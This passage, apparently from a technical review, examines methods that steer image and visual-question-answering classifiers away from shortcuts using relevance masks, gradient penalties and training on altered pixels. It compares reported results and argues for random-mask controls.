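| GroupDRO | 54.4% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 66.3% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 64.3% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | 38.0% | 85.1% | 84.1% |

The large gains over ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA are weak evidence of the penalty's effect, because eX2L and GroupDRO both draw training images equally from every group, while ordinary training here does not. In an early test on Waterbirds validation images, eX2L with cosine similarity scored 85.7% with balanced sampling and 18.1% without it. Medina and colleagues do not report a network with balanced sampling and no penalty, which would have isolated the penalty's effect.

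The result on Spawrious is more promising, because GroupDRO also had balanced sampling there and did no better than ordinary training. But the result depends heavily on the similarity measure, and the three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points for the best version and 36.1 for the worst.

Because the loss trains both networks, it can also make the heatmaps less similar in an unintended way, by moving the second classifier's heatmap away from the background while the first one's stays there. The second classifier's own loss discourages this only as long as that classifier needs the background to predict the confounder.

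Medina and colleagues chose Grad-CAM over input-gradient methods because, they argued, many input-gradient methods barely respond to what a network has learned. They cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) for this, but plain input gradients and Grad-CAM both passed that study's tests. The methods that failed were guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The objection therefore does not apply to a penalty like RRR's.

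### Masks from the model's own gradients

Saliency guided training uses no information about relevance beyond what the model has already learned. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted less noisy saliency maps. At each step, they compute the input gradient, replace the $k$ input values with the smallest gradients by random values, and call the result $\tilde x$. The loss is

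$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(\tilde x)\big),$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The gradient only selects the pixels. The loss itself penalises a change in the output, so this is not a gradient penalty, although it encourages small gradients on the selected pixels. $\lambda = 1$ worked in all their experiments, while $k$ depends on the dataset. On small colour photographs, training took about 124 epochs of 75 seconds, compared with 118 epochs of 24 seconds for ordinary training.

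The resulting maps are visibly cleaner. On handwritten digits, Ismail and colleagues also replaced the most salient pixels with black ones and found that accuracy fell faster than for an ordinary network, which suggests that the maps had become more faithful. Black is a fair replacement here because the background of a digit is normally black.

However, a strong shortcut has a large gradient, so the method does not randomise it. For the score with a weight of 0.5 on the lung and 2 on the marker, the method with $k = 1$ randomises the lung reading, because its gradient is smaller, and trains the model to give the same answer without it. The map becomes sharper because the model now relies even more on the marker. "Find another explanation" instead penalises the largest gradients.

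Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, replace the fixed rule with a second network that learns to draw masks. Their method, ALIGN, trains this masker and the classifier in turn. If $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class, the masker minimises

$$\big(f_y(M x) - f_y((1-M)x) - 1\big)^2$$

plus terms that keep the mask small and smooth. In other words, the classifier should be confident when it sees only the masked region and unsure when it sees only the rest. The classifier then trains to make its Grad-CAM heatmap match the mask.

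Nothing in this objective refers to the object. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water, and gives "boat" a probability of 0.9 when it sees only the water and 0.3 when it sees only the boat. A mask over the water has a loss of $(0.9 - 0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.16$, while a mask over the boat has a loss of $(0.3 - 0.9 - 1)^2 = 2.56$. Unless the water takes up far more of the image, the masker will select the water, and the classifier will then learn to concentrate on it. ALIGN trains the classifier alone for the first 200 steps, which gives it time to learn such a shortcut.

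Hong and colleagues evaluated both methods by training networks on photographs from one source and testing them on photographs from another. VLCS combines four collections of everyday photographs, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of animals taken by cameras at four fixed locations. The table gives the paper's accuracies, averaged over the 12 pairs of training and test sources in each dataset.

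| Training | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.6% | 31.1% |
| Saliency guided training | 63.4% | 33.7% |
| ALIGN | 65.9% | 31.8% |

According to the paper, ALIGN outperforms the alternatives in most such tests. It has the best accuracy in 8 of the 12 pairs on VLCS, but in only one of 12 on Terra Incognita, where one would most hope for a benefit because a fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly. One would expect such small and inconsistent differences from methods that have no information about which cues are wrong.

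### How mask errors reach the classifier

The same mask error has different effects depending on what the loss acts on:

| Method | Source of the mask | What the loss acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | labelled neurons | input gradient, or output under noise |
| GALS | CLIP and a sentence | input gradient |
| Fel and colleagues | human importance maps | input gradient |
| RRR and GradMask on aircraft | detector and SAM | input gradient |
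| Basciano and colleagues | detector and SAM | class activation map |
| Chefer and colleagues | foreground segmentation | attention-based relevance |
| Medina and colleagues | confounder classifier | Grad-CAM |
| Hong and colleagues | learned masker | Grad-CAM |
| Ismail and colleagues | the model's own gradients | output under random values |

A slightly misplaced mask edge matters when the penalty applies to single pixels, but has little effect when it applies to a coarse heatmap. But an error that covers a whole object affects every method.

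The two-feature model shows what such errors do to a gradient penalty. Suppose the mask wrongly leaves out the lung in a share $a$ of the images and correctly leaves out the marker in a share $b$. The average loss becomes

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + \lambda\,(a\, w_1^2 + b\, w_2^2),$$

and setting its derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\lambda b}{1 + \lambda a} .$$

With a perfect mask, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the ratio is $\lambda$ and can grow without limit. If the mask has errors, the ratio cannot exceed $b/a$, which is 4 when the mask is wrong about each feature in 20% of the images.

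| $\lambda$ | Perfect mask: lung, marker | Mask with 20% errors: lung, marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.27, 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.48, 0.05 | 0.23, 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50, 0.005 | 0.045, 0.012 |

Raising $\lambda$ therefore cannot make up for a poor mask. Beyond a certain point, it mainly shrinks both weights until the model stops responding to anything. If the mask leaves out the lung more often than the marker, $b/a$ falls below 1, and even a very strong penalty leaves the model relying more on the marker than on the lung.

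Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing idealised models. If a model uses the background, its output changes when the background changes. A model that uses only part of the object avoids this problem, but its expected error on familiar data can never be lower than that of a model that uses the whole object. The argument assumes that training produces such models.

Their experiments suggest how much this matters. They trained ALIGN's classifier with different masks and tested it on photographs from the same collection:

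| Guidance | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| SAM masks | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Learned masks | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

Accuracy with the SAM masks is lower than with no guidance on all four collections, although the paper's text describes them as an improvement. The SAM masks also do worse than masks made from the brightness of each pixel, which have no connection with the object. SAM divides an image into segments without information about the task, and in the paper's examples it sometimes selects the surroundings, small fragments or almost nothing. Basciano and colleagues' masks were more useful, probably because they gave SAM boxes from a detector that had searched for named parts.

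However, lower accuracy on familiar photographs does not prove that a mask is bad, because a good mask can also exclude helpful context. Hong and colleagues also obscured everything outside the mask in each test image with noise. An ordinary classifier scored 80.0% on VOC2007 with SAM masks and 85.9% with learned ones, compared with 85.4% on whole images. A mask that preserved a shortcut would also do well on this test, because the shortcut still works in those photographs, so high accuracy does not prove that a mask is good.

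It is more informative to compare human outlines with a sample of the masks, or with the maps of a network trained on those masks. Basciano and colleagues compared the network's maps with outlines from a separate collection and got the score of 0.74. When they raised the detector's confidence threshold for counting a part as visible from 0.20 to 0.25, the score fell to 0.71, so even a minor setting in the mask program affects what the classifier learns. Human outlines can confirm that a mask is on the engine, but someone still has to decide whether the classifier should rely on the engine.

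## Visual question answering and the test with random regions

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. The usual shortcut is to rely on the wording of the question instead of the image. For example, a model can answer "yellow" when asked what colour the bananas are, even if the ones in the photograph are green. No mask over the image can exclude this shortcut, so researchers have instead trained models to rely more on the relevant parts of the image, hoping that this would make the models rely less on the wording.

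### A test set with different common answers

*VQA-CP*, where CP stands for "changing priors", tests for this shortcut. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced it by redistributing the questions of an existing dataset. *Check It Again* (2021) describes the second version, which groups questions into 65 categories by their opening words. The common answers in each category differ between training and testing. For "What sport", the most common answer might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing. All the models in the 2017 paper did much worse on VQA-CP than on the original split.

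Most of the experiments below use the UpDn model. An object detector finds regions in the photograph and describes each with a list of numbers, called its features. The model weights the regions by their relevance to the question, combines them and predicts an answer. The relevance mask therefore has one entry per region, and the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the region's features.

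### HINT

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps from people who had sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. The maps cover about 6% of the data. A region's human score is the average map value inside its box, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside. The network's importance for region $r$ is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score $s_y$ with respect to the region's features $v_{ri}$:

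$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial v_{ri}} .$$

Human scores lie between 0 and 1, but gradients have no fixed scale, so HINT compares only the rankings. Its loss is

$$\ell + \lambda \sum_{(r, r')} \lvert \alpha_r - \alpha_{r'} \rvert ,$$

where the sum covers the pairs of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people. (The paper puts a weight of 10 on $\ell$ instead, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.1$.)

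Suppose people rank a skateboard above a boy and the boy above a tree, and the network's importances are 1, 3 and 0. Only the skateboard and the boy are in the wrong order, so the sum is $|1 - 3| = 2$. If all three importances were zero, the sum would also be zero, so a model that ignores the picture gets no penalty from this term. Only the classification loss discourages ignoring the picture, and the wording of the question already helps to keep that loss low in training.

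HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. On VQAv2, the ordinary dataset, whose common answers do not change between training and test, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights gave only 39.4% on VQA-CP. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to the later layers, which can ignore a region even if its attention weight is high. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and 0.10 with the attention weights.

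The gain varied widely by question type. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3% on yes-or-no questions but fell from 12.0% to 10.6% on questions with numerical answers, which usually require counting objects in the picture.

A related method, SCR, requires only a set of relevant regions, not a ranking of them. It penalises the model when an irrelevant region matters more to the correct answer than a relevant one, or when the most important region for the correct answer matters even more to a wrong answer. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, reported 49.5% on VQA-CP with regions taken from people's written explanations and 48.5% with regions chosen automatically from words in the question and answer.

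### Training with the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained HINT and SCR with regions that should not help. For "irrelevant" regions, they replaced each human score $h$ with $1 - h$. For random regions, they drew scores between 0 and 1, either once for all of training or again in every epoch. All training started from a trained UpDn model, and the table gives accuracies averaged over five runs.

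| Regions | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test | HINT, VQA-CP training | SCR, VQA-CP training | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
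| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On the VQA-CP test set, the choice of regions made a difference of at most 0.2 points, compared with gains of 8 to 9 points over UpDn. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the versions of either method. The versions also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. HINT's results with human regions matched those of its other versions on 90–92% of questions.

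Shrestha and colleagues conclude that both losses act as general regularisers, lowering training accuracy and so weakening the model's bias towards answers that were common in training. This helps on VQA-CP, where those answers are less common in testing, and hurts on VQAv2, where they are not. HINT's reported gain on VQAv2 appeared only when the model also trained on questions without human maps. The pattern of gains fits this explanation. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in training and less common in testing, so a weaker bias towards "no" raises the score even if the model makes no better use of the image.

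To test the idea, they replaced the region loss with one that uses no regions and pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% on VQA-CP. It is less clear why this helps. If an answer is correct in a share $q$ of similar cases, its best score falls from $q$ to $q/(1+\lambda)$. All scores shrink by the same factor, so a fully trained, sufficiently flexible model would give the same answers as before. The gain must come from the course of training or from limits on what the network can represent.

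The human regions made the explanations slightly more plausible, but accuracy was no higher than with random regions. The rank correlation between the model's importances and the human scores was 0.10 for HINT with human regions, about 0.05 for HINT with random regions and 0.01 for UpDn. Even with human regions, for 70% of HINT's correct answers, the region most important to the model was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

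For SCR, the difference between human and random regions also varied by question type, which the overall averages don't show. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 70.3% with human regions and 74.7% with random ones. On questions that need neither a number nor a yes or no, it scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with random ones. The human regions may have helped a little on these questions, where the answer is harder to guess, although UpDn already scored 47.2% on them.

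Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a model that truly used the right regions would improve on both the training and the test data. This requirement is too strict. The question's wording helps a model predict the answers in the training data, so a model that stops relying on it loses accuracy there. The comparison with random regions is better evidence because it does not depend on this requirement.

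### What a gain with random masks means

The total gain from a masked loss combines the effect of adding the loss term with any mask and the further effect of using the correct mask. HINT gains 8.1 points in total, and random regions alone give 8.0. If wrong masks help as much as correct ones, the gain is not evidence that the model learned where to look. The model may still have learned this, but showing it requires other evidence.

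A gradient penalty can show the same effect in the two-feature model of lung and marker. Take $\lambda = 10$ and compare a mask that always marks the marker as irrelevant with one that marks either the lung or the marker at random in each image. Both mark one input out of two. Now test the models where the marker is random, assuming that the noise in the lung reading follows a normal distribution:

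| Input marked as irrelevant | Weight on lung | Weight on marker | Accuracy with random markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Lung or marker, at random | 0.12 | 0.15 | 70% |
| Marker | 0.48 | 0.05 | 84% |

Random masks account for 20 of the 34 points gained. They penalise large weights in general, and the unpenalised model has one large weight, on the marker. Spreading the weight over both inputs reduces the penalty, so the model starts to use the lung. If an experiment compared only the first and last rows, the whole gain would seem to come from the correct mask.

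### The four objectives of VisFIS

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) aimed to show that regions marked by humans can help beyond their effect as regularisation. Their method adds four terms to the classification loss. Below, $x_M$ is the image with the features of all irrelevant regions replaced by −1, $x_{1-M}$ is the image with the features of the relevant regions replaced by −1, $a$ is the vector of region importances scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the vector of human scores.

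| Objective | Term | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\ell(f(x_M), y)$ | The right answer from the relevant regions alone |
| Uncertainty | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{uniform} \,\Vert\, f(x_{1-M}))$ | No preferred answer without the relevant regions |
| Invariance | $\lVert (1-M)\,a \rVert_1$ | No importance for irrelevant regions |
| Alignment | $-\cos(a, h)$ | Importances that match the human scores |

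Invariance is the closest to RRR, but it uses absolute values instead of squares and, like RRR*, normalises the gradients first. The researchers tried several ways to compute $a$, and the plain input gradient worked best in the combined method.

They used three datasets: CLEVR-XAI, with computer-generated scenes and exact masks; GQA, with photographs and questions generated from lists of the objects in them; and VQA-HAT, with the maps from blurred photographs. For each, they built a test set like the training data and a shifted one with a different mix of questions. They chose all settings on unshifted data. The table gives accuracies with UpDn.

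| Training | CLEVR-XAI | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 71.4% | 36.8% | 51.8% | 31.8% | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| Randomly hidden regions | 71.7% | 39.1% | 51.6% | 31.7% | 38.0% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 71.3% | 38.0% | 51.4% | 32.0% | 36.9% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 71.5% | 37.3% | 51.5% | 31.6% | 37.2% | 28.3% |
| GradMask | 71.2% | 37.5% | 52.1% | 32.0% | 37.7% | 28.7% |
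| VisFIS, human regions | 72.8% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 34.9% | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random regions | 69.7% | 33.3% | 49.8% | 29.9% | 37.2% | 27.5% |

VisFIS is the only method in the table that clearly beats training without human regions on all three datasets, and the gain disappears when random regions replace the human ones. Its accuracy also rises on unshifted data, which would not be expected if the method only weakened the bias towards common answers. The size of the gain is less certain, because it was 7.0 points over ordinary training on the shifted CLEVR-XAI data but only 2.4 to 3.4 points on three other random splits of the same dataset.

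The poor results for HINT and SCR may be partly due to the low weight given to their penalties. Ying and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.001$ for both, whereas Shrestha and colleagues had used 2 for HINT. Tuning on data where the shortcut still works can easily favour a weak penalty.

### Which objective needs the right regions

An appendix to the VisFIS paper gives random regions to one objective at a time and human regions to the other three. These are the accuracies on CLEVR-XAI:

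| Objective with random regions | Unshifted | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Sufficiency | 69.9% | 36.7% |
| Uncertainty | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| Alignment | 71.3% | 39.6% |
| Invariance | 72.6% | 44.2% |

Of the objectives in VisFIS, sufficiency depends most on the right regions. Invariance, the masked gradient penalty, does not depend on them at all, so the successful control for VisFIS as a whole is no evidence for the penalty. Used alone, invariance raised shifted accuracy from 36.8% to 38.9%, but hiding regions at random raised it slightly more, to 39.1%. The ablation does not test the other three objectives without invariance, so the penalty may be a useful regulariser or may contribute nothing.

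### Plausible and faithful explanations

Ying and colleagues also examined about four million individual predictions. They measured fidelity, which they call faithfulness, by keeping or removing an explanation's top-ranked regions and recording how the model's confidence changed. When fidelity was high, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time for the most plausible explanations and about 12.5% of the time for the least plausible. When fidelity was low, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

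The VisFIS paper suggests that human regions help by making faithful explanations more plausible, but acknowledges that these trends need not be causal. For example, an easy question about one large object could lead to both a correct answer and a plausible explanation. Average plausibility, measured by rank correlation, was also lower for VisFIS (0.23) than for ordinary training (0.29), even though VisFIS was more accurate.

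Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that earlier tests were unfair to all these methods. In their GQA experiments, the object detector captured all the necessary information for only 30% of the training questions, so a "relevant" region often lacked the relevant object. They added the missing information in training and tested on questions for which the detector's output was complete. On the shifted questions among these, VisFIS gained 6.3 points over the same training without guidance, compared with 1.7 points in the usual setup. HINT gained 1.6 points, compared with a loss of 1.1 in the usual setup.

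Marking regions by position alone wrongly included many nearby objects and reduced the gain for VisFIS to 3.9 points. This is some evidence that the content of the masks matters, because the images and labels were the same. On VQA-HAT, however, the corrections did not consistently help.

### A random-mask control for gradient penalties

A control for a masked gradient penalty should use masks of the same size and shape as the real ones but unrelated to the evidence. Giving each image another image's mask achieves this if the object's position varies between images. It fails for chest X-rays, because the lungs are always in about the same place and a swapped mask is still mostly right. For these images, the control has to shift the mask to a different part of the image.

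The random masks should be fixed in one set of runs and redrawn in another, because the two can behave very differently. In VisFIS, fixed random regions in the sufficiency objective did serious harm because the model had to give the right answer with the same evidence missing every time. Hiding new regions each time helped slightly. The control also needs its own search for $\lambda$, as thorough as the search for the real masks, and a run without any penalty. Without that run, we can't tell whether real masks do better than random ones only because the random ones do harm. The comparison has to include accuracy under a distribution shift as well as saliency maps.

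Few image-classification studies have run a similar test. Friedrich and colleagues tried unrelated masks, which removed most of RRR's gain on the grey-square digits but almost none of CDEP's. They also tested a version of HINT that rewards Grad-CAM heat on the right region. It raised accuracy on the digits from 78.9% to 96.6%, yet the share of the squares that Grad-CAM highlighted also rose, from 38.7% to 46.8%. It did not help on the clothing images.

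Rao and colleagues reversed the masks on Waterbirds-100, which is a stricter test than using random masks because it should push the network towards the background. In 2026, Basciano and colleagues shuffled their masks of aircraft parts, but they used this control to assess the heatmaps, not accuracy under distribution shift. Hong and colleagues used a similar control, with masks based on pixel brightness, but their test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones. Viviano and colleagues compared the penalties with training on masked images, which tests whether the penalty is necessary but not whether the mask has to be correct.

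*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports that its gradient penalty is particularly effective with noisy annotations. This could mean that the method copes well with annotation errors or that the masks matter little. Training with random masks would help distinguish these explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues, who re-tested the VisFIS objectives on images in 2026, leave training with deliberately uninformative masks to future work.

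*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) matches random masks to human ones by area, but uses them to test a model's evidence after training. Deleting the human-marked regions had five to six times the effect of deleting random regions of the same size. Deleting the whole image had an even larger effect, so the masks in such a comparison need to have the same area.

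## Gradient penalties compared with training on altered irrelevant pixels

A gradient penalty acts only at the training images. Between those images, the network's output can still change with the irrelevant pixels. Heo and colleagues argue against RRR and similar methods for this reason. They instead alter the irrelevant pixels during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer.

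### Zero gradients at the training points

Suppose that a marker is either absent from an X-ray ($x = 0$) or present ($x = 1$), and that it enters the network's score as

$$g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3 .$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 when the marker appears, so the network relies on it. But the derivative, $6x - 6x^2$, is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, the only values that occur in training, so the gradient penalty is zero and does not discourage the network from using the marker.

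Heo and colleagues show the effect with a small network that classifies points in a plane. Only the horizontal coordinate is relevant, so the ideal decision boundaries are vertical lines. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was almost vertical near every training point but curved between them, so the vertical coordinate could still change the predicted class. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary. Training on a range of altered inputs gave nearly vertical lines without weight decay.

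They explain this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a "length scale" sets how quickly the functions can vary. They fit it to the training labels and require a zero derivative with respect to the irrelevant input at every training point. Even with this constraint, they find that moving the irrelevant input changes the fitted function roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The change is small only if the length scales are very long, which makes the whole function very smooth. A long length scale for the irrelevant input alone would solve the problem, but a neural network has no such setting. Weight decay smooths the network's response to all inputs, including the relevant ones.

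For training on altered inputs, they derive an upper limit on the change that also depends on smoothness. But this limit shrinks as training covers more values of the irrelevant input, so the function need not become smoother.

The first proof is loose because it multiplies inequalities by quantities that may be negative, so it is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. A similar analysis of a network with one hidden layer is easier to picture. A ReLU that is off at the training point can switch on when the irrelevant input changes, and larger weights can make the resulting change in the output larger.

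### Three ways to alter the irrelevant pixels

The alternative loss is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + (1-M)\,\epsilon),\, y\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a change to the pixels, $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any one pixel and $\alpha$ is a weight. The factor $1 - M$ leaves the relevant pixels alone. In the marker example, a change of 0.3 moves the score from 0 to 0.216, although the gradient at 0 is zero, and a change of 1 reveals the marker's full effect.

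Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- **Random noise** replaces the maximum with an average over several random changes.
- **Projected gradient descent (PGD)** searches for a harmful change. It repeatedly moves the irrelevant pixels in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\kappa$. They used seven steps. The search can miss the worst change.
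- **Interval bound propagation (IBP)** computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output. The loss then uses the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others.

IBP computes a range for each unit's output, layer by layer. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on the lung input, which is fixed at 1, and a weight of 2 on the marker input, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The unit's total input lies between −1 and 3, so its ReLU output lies between 0 and 3. These ranges can be much too wide. If the next layer subtracts one copy of this unit from another, the true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −3 to 3. The errors grow with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP only for small networks.

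### A shortcut spread over many pixels

Heo and colleagues also describe a weakness of training on altered pixels. In their linear example, $D$ irrelevant inputs are exact copies of the label, and one relevant input is the label plus noise of variance $1/K$, where $K$ is called the precision. Training adds random noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant inputs. Each copy then measures the label with a precision of 1, and the best estimate weights each measurement by its precision. The relevant input gets a weight of

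$$\frac{K}{K + D}$$

and each copy gets $1/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$ and $D = 90$, the relevant input has a weight of only 0.1, while the copies together have 0.9. Each copy is noisy, but averaging 90 of them cancels most of the noise.

In this linear model, a gradient penalty has exactly the same weakness. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the irrelevant inputs, the expected squared error is

$$(y - w \cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_d (1 - M_d)\, w_d^2 ,$$

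which is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Either method can overcome the copies if it is strong enough. Setting $\sigma^2 = 100$ raises the weight on the relevant input to 0.92.

A worst-case change is more effective here because it moves all the copies in the same direction. It shifts the output by $\kappa$ times the sum of the absolute weights on the copies, which does not fall when the same total weight is spread over more copies. But in a deep network, the worst change is harder to find when the irrelevant region has many pixels.

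### Results on four datasets

Heo and colleagues made Decoy MNIST harder because all the methods had done equally well on the easier version. In the harder version, one half of each image contains a digit and the other half a decoy, with their positions chosen at random. The decoy's colour reveals the label in training images, but corresponds to a randomly chosen wrong digit in validation and test images.

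The other datasets are the sugar beet leaves, the skin lesions and a subset of Salient ImageNet with six classes and around 600 images. The test images of leaves have a uniform background in the average training colour. The skin lesion groups are cancers, benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one. The researchers chose each method's settings using validation data. For the first three datasets, the table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, over three runs. The last column gives relative core sensitivity (RCS), where 100 is best.

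| Training | Decoy MNIST (%) | Plants (%) | Skin (%) | ImageNet subset, accuracy (%) | ImageNet subset, RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 / 15.1 | 54.8 / 71.3 | 55.9 / 77.3 | 96.4 | 47.9 |
| GroupDRO | 28.1 / 64.1 | 58.0 / 74.2 | 58.5 / 66.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 / 72.5 | 68.2 / 72.4 | 60.2 / 76.4 | 88.3 | 52.5 |
| CDEP | 10.0 / 14.5 | 54.2 / 67.9 | 60.9 / 73.4 | not tested | not tested |
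| Random noise | 19.5 / 29.5 | 64.5 / 76.3 | 55.2 / 77.1 | not tested | not tested |
| PGD | 51.4 / 67.6 | 78.5 / 79.8 | 64.4 / 78.7 | 93.8 | 58.7 |
| IBP | 47.6 / 68.1 | 73.8 / 76.6 | 64.2 / 75.1 | not tested | not tested |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 / 96.9 | 76.7 / 79.4 | 67.5 / 79.6 | 94.6 | 65.0 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0 / 96.9 | 80.1 / 81.7 | 65.2 / 78.4 | not tested | not tested |

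On Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy was about 50% with either PGD or the gradient penalty alone and 95.8% with both. Most of this gain remained when $\lambda$ varied from 0.1 to 5 with $\kappa = 3$, with worst-group accuracy between 87.6% and 95.8%. It fell to 57.2% when $\lambda$ was almost zero, and to 30.0% when $\lambda$ was 1 but $\kappa$ was only 0.1.

The 46.2% for the gradient penalty alone is less certain. An appendix reports results for six values of $\lambda$, and worst-group accuracy never exceeds 36.2%. One row also repeats the GroupDRO result exactly, which looks like a copying error. The 46.2% may come from a different weight decay, which the researchers tuned separately for the gradient penalty.

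The plant images test the objection more directly, because the researchers also added increasing amounts of noise to the background. With the least noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% for the gradient penalty alone and 67.2% for the penalty combined with PGD. With the most noise, it was 34.8% and 50.8%, compared with 22.0% for ordinary training. The gradient penalty alone thus protects well against small changes but less well against large ones, as the objection predicts. PGD has an advantage in this test because it trains the network on altered backgrounds.

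### Gradients inside and outside the mask

To explain why the methods work so well together on Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues measured the length of the input gradient on the decoy half of each training image, and the ratio of that length to the length on the digit half. The table gives medians.

| Training | Gradient on the decoy | Decoy gradient divided by digit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
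| IBP | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The gradient penalty made the network insensitive to both the decoy and the digit. These figures imply a gradient of only about 0.009 for the digit. With IBP, the network was far more sensitive to the digit than to the decoy, but it still reacted strongly to the decoy. Heo and colleagues report that both measures were low when they combined the two methods. They give no gradient measurements for PGD.

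This explanation is probably incomplete. The size of a gradient depends on the scale of the outputs, so the ratio is the better guide to what a network relies on. By that measure, the IBP network relies on the decoy much less, yet its worst-group accuracy is only 1.4 points higher. Ratios at the training images are weak evidence of what happens when the decoy changes completely.

General insensitivity could also explain why accuracy on the ImageNet subset fell from 96.4% with ordinary training to 88.3% with the gradient penalty. The test set has about 150 images (a quarter of 600), so the drop amounts to roughly 12 images. With noise on the irrelevant region, the penalised network scored 82.2% and the ordinary network 87.5%. Adding PGD to the penalty gave 94.6% on clean images and 93.8% on noisy ones. RCS also measures resistance to noise, which favours methods that train on altered pixels.

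### The cost for skin lesions

On the skin data, the gradient penalty raised accuracy for benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy for cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining PGD with the penalty gave 69.6% for these benign lesions and 70.4% for cancers. A method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy while missing more cancers, which a doctor might not accept.

Heo and colleagues also covered the patches in benign images with an average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with PGD, from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with IBP and the gradient penalty. So networks trained to withstand altered patches still seemed to treat a patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The results varied widely between runs, and Heo and colleagues do not report this test for ordinary training or the gradient penalty alone.

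On the skin data, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, while IBP took 2.2 times as long and PGD 4.9 times. Combined with the gradient penalty, IBP took 3.5 times as long as ordinary training and PGD 7.0 times.

### Penalising gradients around each image

A gradient penalty can also cover the space around each training image. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* penalises the largest masked gradient in each image's neighbourhood. In the marker example, the gradient at $x = 0$ is zero, but the largest gradient within a distance of 0.3 is 1.26, so this penalty detects the marker. If the masked gradient has length at most $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, moving the irrelevant pixels by a distance $r$ within it changes the output by at most $\delta r$.

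The paper estimates the largest gradient by random sampling, by a search similar to PGD, or with interval bounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Decoy MNIST here is the original version, with small squares in the corners.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
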